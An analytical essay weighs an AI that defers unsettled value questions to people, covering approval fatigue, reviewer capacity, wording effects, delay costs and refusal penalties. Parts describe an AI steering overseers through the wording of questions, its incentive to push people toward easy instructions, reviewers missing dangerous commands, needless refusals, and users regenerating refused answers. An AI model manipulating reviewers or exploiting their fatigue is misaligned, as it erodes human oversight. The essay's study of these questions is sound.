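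Christiano's argument is strongest where people agree, such as on not wanting to be killed. If people haven't settled a value question, they may not have an answer for an AI to predict yet. The Americans in the survey about communist journalists answered differently depending on the order of the questions, so an AI that predicted their answers would first have to choose an order.

Christiano also argued that a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to involve people, because they would have no abilities that it lacked. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could be far better than people at solving well-defined problems and still have aims they would reject. Another reason to involve people in value questions is that the decision may be theirs to make, just as a government that could forecast an election perfectly would still have to hold it.

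### Approval by habit

Asking people helps little if they approve everything without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why, by default, the company no longer asks most users of its coding agent to approve individual actions. Users had been approving 97% of the requests, but most of the actions were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people were careless.

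Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw an approval request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was defending a change to its product. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half.

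*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an AI can become less safe by asking more often, because every request uses some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose one AI refers all its dangerous actions to a tired reviewer, who catches 5% of them. Another AI refers only half of its dangerous actions, but it asks so seldom that its reviewer catches 17% of those, or 8.5% of the total.

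This favors the residue proposal over asking about every action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may have read the plans more carefully, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with. But even under the residue proposal, each of the 210 reviewers would have to answer 48 questions a day. Each question would get ten minutes, much longer than most people spend on an approval request, but judging 48 moral disputes a day would still be exhausting.

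Reviewers may defer to the AI's recommendation even when they are paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers could measure this because each mammogram had a correct rating. Nobody could check a minister's answer in the same way to show that she had deferred too readily to an AI's advice about the dementia cure.

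*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. They should also have to give reasons when they agree with it, and somebody should audit a sample of those agreements. Disagreeing should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These remedies seem sensible, but they create more work. If two people had to answer each question independently, the number of reviewers would double from 210 to 420.

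### Who words the question?

An AI can influence the answer through how it words the question, even if it recommends nothing. When it asks people whether to release the dementia cure, it could accurately describe the drug as one that restores memory and leaves patients calmer, or as one that permanently makes a hundred million people less ambitious.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 participants saw mock search results on publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary ended up with attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw no summary. People may not notice this influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews with 278 participants, who often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Asking members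 of the citizens' assembly whether the AI had swayed them would therefore be a poor way to check for its influence.

An AI may also influence people on purpose. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* points out that an AI that follows instructions can expect to succeed more often if its instructions are easy. Unless its designers prevent it, the AI has an incentive to steer people toward easy instructions. An AI rewarded for finishing projects would have a similar incentive to word its questions so that people say yes.

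To test whether the wording affects the answer, supporters and opponents of the cure could each write a version of the question, with people randomly assigned to answer one or the other. If 60% of one group approved and only 35% of the other did, the result would depend on the wording, and the AI should treat the question as still open. This test would be far too slow for 10,000 questions a day, but worth doing for a decision as large as the dementia cure.

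### Who answers for humanity?

For many questions, it's obvious whom to ask. A patient can decide whether to give up dreaming, and a health ministry can choose between two vaccines. But no existing body has clear authority to accept a more trusting world on everyone's behalf. The United Nations General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion. In a worldwide referendum, about a third of the voters would live in India or China. People disagree about which method would be fairer, so the AI can't choose one without taking a side. If nobody chooses a method, the company that runs the AI will probably end up answering these questions.

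The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level. People would then spend a period he calls the long reflection working out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to bring it about. Ord has guessed that the reflection might deserve centuries or more, and EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists other suggestions that run to millions of years. He told the Future of Life Institute that people don't need to know now which worlds would be best, as long as they avoid the ones that are clearly among the worst.

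In interviews quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill suggests that AIs could help with the reflection by supplying arguments and perhaps creating new moral experiences, while people keep the final judgment or hand it over very gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to simply tell the AIs to work out what is right and do it.

A process this slow suits questions that can wait, such as what to do with other galaxies. It is much less use to people who have dementia now, because they would all die before it finished. Ord wants the delay only for major, irreversible changes to humanity's future, so most of the AI's daily questions would need a faster procedure.

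Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have objected that people can't make humanity secure without first making large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global government and settling space. The long reflection was supposed to follow security but come before those decisions. An AI that left the decisions to the reflection would be waiting for a period that couldn't begin until somebody had made them.

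The reflection might also leave many people out. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about Ord's idea, suggests that participants could lose sympathy for people who disagree, because they would blame the disagreement on a lack of reflection. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord says that current political debate is very poor. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, which he admits is a very high standard.

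### What if people never agree?

Ord accepts that some disagreements may be permanent, and if so, he would look for the best available compromise. MacAskill imagines one part of civilization pursuing art and ordinary flourishing while another pursues pure bliss. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also describes partial agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely route to a very good future.

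Galaxies are easier to divide up than a single society. Each country could decide for itself about the dementia cure, but people who reject it would still live beside people who take it. A majority vote would at least produce an answer, though it wouldn't persuade those who think the majority has no right to decide.

A few unanswered questions can also hold up a great deal of other work. Suppose a project can't finish until every decision it depends on has an answer, and each decision has the same independent chance of remaining unanswered:

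| Decisions the project depends on | Chance it is blocked if 0.1% go unanswered | Chance it is blocked if 0.01% go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, and the AI could often find a way around an open question. But the table shows why leaving even one decision in a thousand to people could stop most large projects if the people didn't answer.

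The AI could keep working by preparing for every possible answer. If the ministry's five questions about the vaccine each had two possible answers, the AI would need up to 32 plans. With twenty such questions, it could need over a million. A superintelligence might be able to write that many plans, but it couldn't build a factory for each.

People could also set a deadline and a provisional answer. The ministry might tell the AI to make the refrigerated vaccine unless it hears otherwise by Friday. This would keep the factory running, and the ministry could still switch to the frozen vaccine for later batches. A provisional answer is harder to justify for the dementia cure, because anyone who preferred that answer would have a reason to keep the argument going until the deadline passed.

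## How much of AI's benefit needs no unsettled value question answered?

Suppose nobody ever answers the questions that a value-conservative AI leaves to humans, so it does only undisputed work. The paralysis objection is then much weaker if that work includes curing most diseases, even if the AI abstains from many other things, but it is serious if the work includes little more than better weather forecasts.

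Better weather forecasts would be worth having even if unsettled value questions stayed unsettled. If an AI's three-day hurricane forecasts were as accurate as today's two-day ones, a coastal town could use the extra day to board up windows and move patients out of its hospital. People may disagree about whether the police should force residents to leave, but that decision belongs to the town's officials, and hardly anyone would want them to make it with a worse forecast.

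### What could an AI do without a dispute?

In his optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei writes that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. The same small group of researchers often makes several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore thinks that more talent could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, but he doubts a hundredfold increase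 is possible, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

He expects AI to make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more, raise crop yields and make clean energy cheaper. Few people would object to any of these aims, or to batteries that don't catch fire and buildings that survive earthquakes. But other benefits on his list are more contentious, and they are often close relatives of the uncontentious ones:

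| Field | Probably little dispute | Probably more dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | A malaria vaccine that needs only one dose | Wiping out the mosquitoes that carry malaria |
| Genetic disease | Repairing a faulty gene in a consenting adult | Screening embryos for complex traits |
| Mental health | A better treatment for schizophrenia | Changing what healthy people ordinarily feel |
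| Aging | Preventing heart disease | Doubling the human lifespan |
| Peace | Helping people claim the public services they are owed | Military superiority for a coalition of democracies |

Amodei doesn't divide his examples this way, although he expects some embryo screening to be controversial and admits that not everyone shares the values and political choices in his vision. The division is also hard to maintain, because an AI that prevented heart disease, cancer and dementia one at a time might greatly lengthen people's lives without anyone having decided whether that was a good idea.

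Even so, an AI that did only the work in the middle column would do an enormous amount of good. It could also make some disputes less pressing. Amodei thinks preventing Alzheimer's disease will probably be easier than reversing its damage. A preventive drug wouldn't help people who already have the disease, but it could work without changing people's temperaments, and after a few decades hardly anyone would need the disputed dementia cure.

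### Would abundance end the arguments?

People can agree that a treatment is good and still disagree about who should get it. Amodei treats inventing a cure and getting it to everyone as separate problems, and is less confident about the second. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

Some disputes about who gets what exist only because there isn't enough for everyone. The health ministry with $30 million had to choose between a frozen vaccine for the cities and a refrigerated one for the villages. With $60 million it could have bought both. More money wouldn't have settled whether to use the fetal cells, though it might have paid for an alternative.

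Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, fighting over them would make much less sense than cooperating. In a 2024 article of the same name, he explains this with two parties dividing a fixed or growing total. He assumes that each doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to that party.

Suppose two countries each start with half of the total. The table shows how many doublings a country gains if they keep equal shares and if it takes 90%:

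| Growth in total resources | Equal shares | Taking 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 1.43 |
| 1,000-fold | 9.97 | 10.81 |

Taking the larger share always adds about 0.85 of a doubling. Without growth, that is all a country can gain, but after 1,000-fold growth it adds less than a tenth to what the country would gain by sharing. Suppose that fighting for the larger share might destroy all the growth and leave the country with what it had at the start. Fighting is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the growth is below about 59% when the total would grow by 50%, or below about 8% when it would grow 1,000-fold.

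Drexler points out that the argument works only if leaders consider the whole expansion at once. A country that considered only the next doubling would compare a gain of 1 from sharing with a gain of 1.85 from taking 90%, and might well fight. Drexler also makes an exception for people who want power over others, since more resources can't give everyone that.

Some people's desire for resources may never level off. MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research group, give the example of someone who wants to own more and more galaxies, like a collector. Even after 1,000-fold growth, a country that valued every additional unit of resources equally would accept up to a 44% chance of losing that growth in order to take 90% of the resources. Wealth also doesn't seem to make people especially generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of the income their fortunes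 could earn.

Drexler's argument seems strongest for ordinary disputes over money, land and medicine, where most people would be content if they had plenty. It is much weaker for disputes about what anyone should do with these things. Becoming a thousand times richer won't change the mind of someone who thinks it is wrong to alter a sick person's temperament.

### Why counting tasks misleads

Studies of how people use AI show which tasks are common, though they may not directly measure how much of that work is undisputed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues from OpenAI and outside universities, found that practical guidance, looking things up and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Only about 2% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 put about a third of conversations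 on Claude's website and apps in the category of computing and mathematics, which includes fixing software errors.

We can't tell from a topic whether a question is disputed, even though most of this sounds harmless. "Practical guidance" could cover how to boil an egg or whether to move a parent into a nursing home. People also ask today's systems for things those systems can do. No one asks a chatbot to approve a finished cure for dementia, because no chatbot has one to offer. A superintelligence might spend most of its time on projects unlike anything in these studies.

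We also can't infer the share of the benefit from the share of conversations. Suppose a new treatment has to go through discovery, testing, manufacture and allocation, and only allocation is disputed. Three-quarters of the tasks are undisputed, but if the AI abstains from allocating the treatment and nobody else does it, no patient benefits.

The share of undisputed tasks can overstate the share of the benefit people receive, even when most projects go ahead. If ten treatments each involve four tasks and one treatment gets stuck at allocation, 39 of the 40 tasks, or 97.5%, are undisputed. Patients get 90% of the benefit if all ten treatments are equally valuable, but only half if the stuck treatment is worth as much as the other nine together.

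People who disagree about how to allocate a treatment may still prefer any of the proposed allocations to none. One doctor may want to give the first doses to children and another to the oldest patients, but both would rather see either group treated than leave the doses in a warehouse. A default such as the hospital's existing waiting list could therefore be better than nothing to everyone, even if it is nobody's favorite. Patients would lose only the difference between the waiting list and a better rule. The dementia cure is harder because some people think nobody should receive it, so no default will satisfy both them and the people who want it used.

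### Where agreement runs out

Forethought's 2025 essay series, *Better Futures*, makes a more fundamental case against relying on undisputed work. It argues that people with very different values agree about health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they will have to decide what to use their health and wealth for.

Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure malaria. But with enough technology, the first might go on to create minds that are always blissful and want almost nothing, which the second might consider a terrible waste.

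Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. If two people set off from the same place in directions five degrees apart, they will be less than a meter apart after ten meters, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. People have done so little moral reflection that their present agreement may be poor evidence of where more reflection would lead them.

Several of the questions that Forethought raises could affect far more lives than exist now:

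- Population is one of them. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, the United States would have over a billion people today. On one view, the smaller population is an enormous loss of happy lives, while on another, nobody has lost anything.
- People may also create digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, and could design them to enjoy serving others and never complain. It isn't clear whether this would be kind or monstrous.
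- Settling other galaxies would multiply the importance of both questions, because there would be room for vastly more people or digital minds.

MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of its future is only 5% to 10% of what it could be. Unsettled value questions may not account for the whole shortfall, since people could also fail to pursue something they agreed was good. But if he is roughly right, ending disease and poverty would leave most of the future's potential value unsecured.

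People who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much would be lost if an AI left unsettled value questions alone, because they value possible futures differently. Suppose today's world is worth 1 point and a world without disease or poverty is worth 10. Someone who wants to fill the galaxies with happy minds might give the best possible future a million points, so ending disease and poverty would achieve 0.001% of what is possible. Someone who cares only about ordinary human lives on Earth might give the best future 12 points, so the same work would achieve 83%.

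Either way, the world would be ten times better than it is now. According to one comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one needn't be "barren" or hollow. Our own world without its harm and pain might be worth only that fraction, and most people would be delighted to live in it.

### What does delay cost?

The case for a value-conservative AI is much stronger because the galaxies will still be there in a thousand years, so settling them can wait. Bostrom (2003) calculates in *Astronomical Waste* that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on his most conservative assumptions. He still concludes that people who want as many happy lives as possible should care more about safety than speed.

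Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for a billion years, raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of that use, far more than a delay of a few centuries would lose. Bostrom's argument covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. A permanent mistake about digital minds could well count, so waiting for a better answer would be worthwhile even if it made such a mistake only slightly less likely.

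But waiting is also dangerous. If humanity faced a 0.01% chance of extinction each year while it decided, a century of debate would carry a risk of about 1%, which would cancel a one-percentage-point improvement in the chance of a good future. An AI that left the question of galaxies open would therefore need to keep the world safe in the meantime.

For people alive now, delay matters much more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day and considers only the interests of those who already exist. He compares building superintelligence with surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability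 *x* of killing everyone, their life expectancy goes up when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom's earlier model compares launching now with never launching, though few people think those are the only options. His next model allows people to wait while researchers make the AI safer. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is about eight months when research reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year, about 3.2 years when it reduces it by 30%, and about 1.3 years when it reduces it by 90%. The delay is longest at intermediate rates because waiting gains little when research is slow, and fast research soon removes most of the risk. His more detailed models often favor developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

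The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, regards *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, another critic expects people to quote its calculations in favor of speed, even though the calculations leave out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people. He thinks that approach could be one part of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament.

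His figures are also for a delay to everything superintelligence could do, whereas a value-conservative AI would delay only the disputed part. Suppose an AI could prevent 100,000 of the 170,000 daily deaths, 90,000 of them with treatments that nobody disputes. Withholding all its treatments for a year would allow 36.5 million preventable deaths. Withholding only the disputed ones would allow 3.65 million, which is still a terrible number of deaths for a year of debate.

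### Who pays for the wait?

Delay would mostly harm people who are already close to death. If we assume for simplicity that a person's risk of dying stays the same each year, someone who can expect to live two more years has about an 8% chance of surviving a five-year debate over a treatment, while someone who can expect another sixty has a 92% chance. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer superintelligence to arrive sooner, at least if they consider only their own interests. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favor a shorter delay.

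Some people would object that a person of eighty has already had a full life, so the young should count for more. Bostrom thinks this view seems attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might be able to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

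With the dementia cure, young people also have the most at stake if the AI acts too soon. They would live longest in a more trusting and less ambitious society, and their children would grow up in it. If only existing people count, five years of debate is a heavy loss to the patients. *Astronomical Waste* implies that the loss is negligible if the delay makes a permanent mistake even slightly less likely. An AI that used either view to set its deadline would take a side in population ethics.

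The AI might not have to set a single deadline for everyone. Hospitals already let some dying patients try drugs that regulators haven't approved. The AI could offer the cure first to patients who are unlikely to live until the debate ends and who chose it while they were still able to. If they were two million of the hundred million patients, they would probably be too few to change a society's character. People could keep debating whether to offer it to the other 98 million, most of whom would have time to wait for an answer.

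## Do users leave cautious assistants for permissive ones?

The competitiveness objection assumes that users can choose less cautious systems and that enough of them will. No one has yet had to choose between a cautious superintelligence and a permissive one, but researchers have studied how people react when today's assistants decline requests. The refusal penalty is the loss of a user's approval or continued use after a refusal.

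Users who dislike a refusal may still continue the conversation, and those who abandon it may return to the same assistant the next day. Studies of votes and ratings therefore test the objection less directly than studies of which assistants people use.

### Votes against refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two language models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest.

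In an ethical refusal, the model declines on grounds such as safety or law, for example when someone asks how to hack a computer. In a technical refusal, the model declines because it can't do the task, such as looking up today's gold price. When the model gives a disclaimer, it raises one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
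|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Even a normal answer wins only 36% of the time, because nearly a third of comparisons end in a tie. Users seem to mind ethical refusals more than technical ones. After adjusting for the competing models and the length of their answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one.

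The penalty was smaller when the request was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when an automated moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% when it hadn't. But the tool flagged only 30% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. The others included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, which a sensible value-conservative AI might well have answered, so part of the penalty was for needless refusals.

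The person who votes on a response is also the person who asked for it. Someone who asks for help with a fraud will probably vote against a refusal, and the intended victim doesn't get a vote. We can infer from a low win rate that refusals annoy the people who receive them, which is what the competitiveness objection relies on, but not that the refusals were wrong.

Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers. If a refusal is 37 percentage points less likely to win, refusing that often lowers a model's overall win rate by about one point. An AI that declined a quarter of all requests would lose about nine points if the penalty per refusal stayed the same. A developer who wants a high Arena ranking therefore has little to gain from removing refusals unless the model refuses often.

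### Can better wording help?

Longer ethical refusals did better in Pasch's data, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the style of a refusal directly. They gave 480 Americans a motive for each request they were to make, either innocent or malicious. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for ways to offend people. Each participant then rated eight replies, which came in five styles:

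- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal with an offer of safer information
- a vague reply on the general topic, with no usable details
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Vague replies reduced satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations and offers of safer information fell in between.

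A value-conservative AI shouldn't copy the vague reply, because users can't tell from it that the chatbot is holding something back. A family that asked about treatments for dementia and got a few pleasant paragraphs about memory might never learn that the cure exists. The AI could instead explain honestly why it was waiting, but this would probably win back less goodwill than the vague reply.

The researchers had prepared the replies in advance, and the participants were role-playing. The participants lost nothing they needed and had no chance to try another chatbot, so their stated willingness to return is weak evidence of what they would do.

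### Do people carry on after a refusal?

Simply counting the users in conversation logs who left after a refusal would overstate the refusal's effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever answer they get. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the estimate to about 3 points.

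Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addresses this problem by treating chance as a natural experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request from one user and grant an identical request from another. In one case, two people asked Vicuna-13b for the same violent speech by a gangster. One left after the model refused, while the other got an answer and continued the conversation.

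Suppose 100 people send the same request and the model refuses 40 of them at random. If 30 of the 60 who got an answer send another message, but only 16 of the 40 who were refused do, the refusal has reduced the share who continue from 50% to 40%.

Most requests in the logs don't have an exact duplicate, so Kireyev compared similar ones and adjusted statistically for content and risk. The estimates could still be wrong if the models were reacting to something the adjustment missed, such as a disguised attempt to trick them.

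The study covers 15 models, some with two groups of users, which gives 19 cases. Kireyev could measure 13 of these cases precisely. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the other six.

The loss was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It fell to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. Wording may matter here too, since the loss was 16.6 points after short refusals by the November version and 9.6 after long ones. The users matter as well. The loss after a refusal by GPT-4o was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample that Kireyev had weighted toward risky requests.

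Some users continue after a refusal because they want to get around it, not because they are content with the model's caution. For GPT-3.5, the estimate was that refusals made users more likely to continue, though the margin of error was too wide to be sure. Of all follow-up messages, 41% were empty, which made the model try again and often produced what it had just refused. Of the follow-ups that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the request.

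The method works only if a model is inconsistent, refusing some requests while answering similar ones. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and its refusals were so predictable that it had answered too few similar requests for a comparison. A value-conservative AI that reliably abstained from the same things would be just as hard to study, because no users would have received answers to the kinds of requests it refused.

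Kireyev measured only whether the user sent the next message, on models that developers have long since replaced. The logs come from research websites that attract enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev cites an earlier study of a bank's chatbot for evidence about users leaving permanently. In that study, about 45% of long-term departures followed a single exchange that made no progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. This suggests that some customers give up quickly, although those failures weren't moral refusals.

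### Do permissive assistants win the market?

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate which models people would choose for safe and risky requests. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source models but gave better answers and held larger market shares, which suggests that refusals don't drive most people away. The weaker open-source models competed effectively for the risky requests.

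Suppose 5% of requests are risky, and a strict model gets 70% of the ordinary requests but only 20% of the risky ones. Its overall share is 67.5%. If a regulator made every model equally strict, and this model then got 70% of the risky requests too, its share would rise to 70%. Kireyev and Vitorino likewise conclude that uniform rules could increase the larger companies' dominance. Those companies might therefore welcome a rule that made everyone cautious, even though they lose some users when they alone are cautious.

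The proprietary models led because their answers were better. An equally good model that refused less might have done better still, so their lead doesn't show that strictness has no competitive downside.

Surveys suggest that permissiveness attracts a minority of users. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. The 26 people who rated Grok, xAI's assistant, gave its content policy as their most important reason for using it. Content restrictions were the second most common complaint about AI assistants, at 15% of responses, behind false information at 22%.

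In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 and weighted the results to match that population. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Grok for 1.8%. About 20% had used Grok in the past month, so most people who used it had a different main assistant. Zou didn't ask about refusals, and Grok differs from its rivals in many other ways, so we can't tell how much its content policy helped or hurt.

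People can use a second assistant without leaving the first. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 53% had used at least three. Zou found a weaker pattern among users in general, about 43% of whom deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. Someone whose usual assistant refuses a request can quickly get an answer from another and then return.

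If users go elsewhere only for the requests a cautious assistant refuses, the company keeps its customers but loses those requests. That would be tolerable if the company cared only about revenue. It would be much worse if the company wanted to keep a value question open, because a family that used a cautious AI for everything except a dementia cure would still have the cure. Surveys of people's main assistants could miss these switches completely.

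Switching may be harder for businesses that build software on these models. In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) studied a marketplace where developers can reach many models through one service. When a model's price changed, demand shifted about 15 times more strongly toward others of its kind, open-source or proprietary, than toward the other kind. Lisk measured reactions to price, not refusals, but if developers react to refusals in the same way, a strict proprietary model would probably lose more of them to a slightly less strict proprietary rival than to a very permissive open-source one.

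Users also value some kinds of restraint. Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month to prevent human reviewers from reading their conversations, and about $15 for highly sensitive tasks. This preference could put an AI that refers unsettled value questions to other people at a disadvantage. A patient might accept that the AI has to ask someone about her treatment, yet still prefer a competing AI that doesn't share her medical history.

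### Departures and protests

The refusal penalty seems likely to appear in companion apps, which let people chat with invented characters. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt by Character.AI users after the company added new content filters. Users wrote hundreds of angry posts on the app's own forum and set up other forums to protest or look for alternatives.

However, the filters were one grievance among many. The company had also added advertisements, usage limits and age checks, and had replaced several popular models with one that many users hated. The article doesn't give figures for how many people left, and people who say they are quitting don't always quit.

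The best-known movement of users in 2026 was toward Anthropic, after it refused to loosen its safeguards on military uses of Claude. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over the refusal on a Friday at the end of February. The disputed safeguards concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, the same day.

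By Saturday, Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. It led on all types of phone by Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reported a 775% increase in one-star reviews of ChatGPT. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT rose 295% in a single day. Both percentages come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower.

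Percentages like these can make a small change look large. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes an app each day, an increase of 295% means about four in 1,000 do. Download rankings measure new downloads, not how many people keep using an app. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

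Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) covers a slightly later period. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the school, said that OpenAI's number of active users was basically flat in the immediate aftermath, while Anthropic's went "way up". The publicity had apparently brought in enough new users of AI assistants to make up for those who left ChatGPT. McCarthy and his colleagues had found a similar pattern in app data from 2023 to 2025, when each major new model coincided with growth across the whole market. They warn that this pattern may not last once the market's growth slows.

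The episode shows that a public refusal can attract users. But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon, not the people downloading Claude, who could admire the company's principles without giving anything up. A man might join a boycott of a company that sells an obedience drug to armies, then switch AI providers when his own won't give his mother the dementia cure.

Anthropic did refuse one customer, the Pentagon, which had a replacement the same day, much as the competitiveness objection predicts. It was only one customer, but its contract was worth as much as a year of $20-a-month subscriptions from more than 800,000 people.

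### When the AI sometimes gives no advice

An assistant can also hold back for reasons other than ethics. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One group received advice on every decision. The other saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random from the middle four. The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help.

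Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those who had experienced abstention took this advice, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The abstaining AI's advantage with self-rated experts came mainly from not tiring them out, rather than from winning them over. When their first answers were wrong, experts who always received advice and experts whose AI sometimes abstained initially took advice at similar rates. Acceptance later fell from 57% to 41% in the first group and rose slightly in the second. The second group also reported less mental effort.

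If this result holds outside the experiment, a hospital's AI might keep doctors' attention longer by occasionally giving no advice. Patients, who have less confidence in their own medical knowledge, might not respond as well. However, the missing advice in the experiment was never very important, and participants could not get it from a competitor. The experiment also used financial decisions, which had better and worse answers, unlike unsettled questions about values.

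### From chatbots to superintelligence

A value-conservative AI asked for the dementia cure could describe it, explain why people disagree about it and ask what the family wants. It wouldn't have to refuse, as a chatbot might refuse to give hacking instructions. None of these studies measures how users react to being asked such a question. The closest evidence may be Pasch's results for ethical disclaimers, which did far better than refusals. A short question might therefore drive away very few users, but a family is unlikely to react the same way to a five-year public debate.

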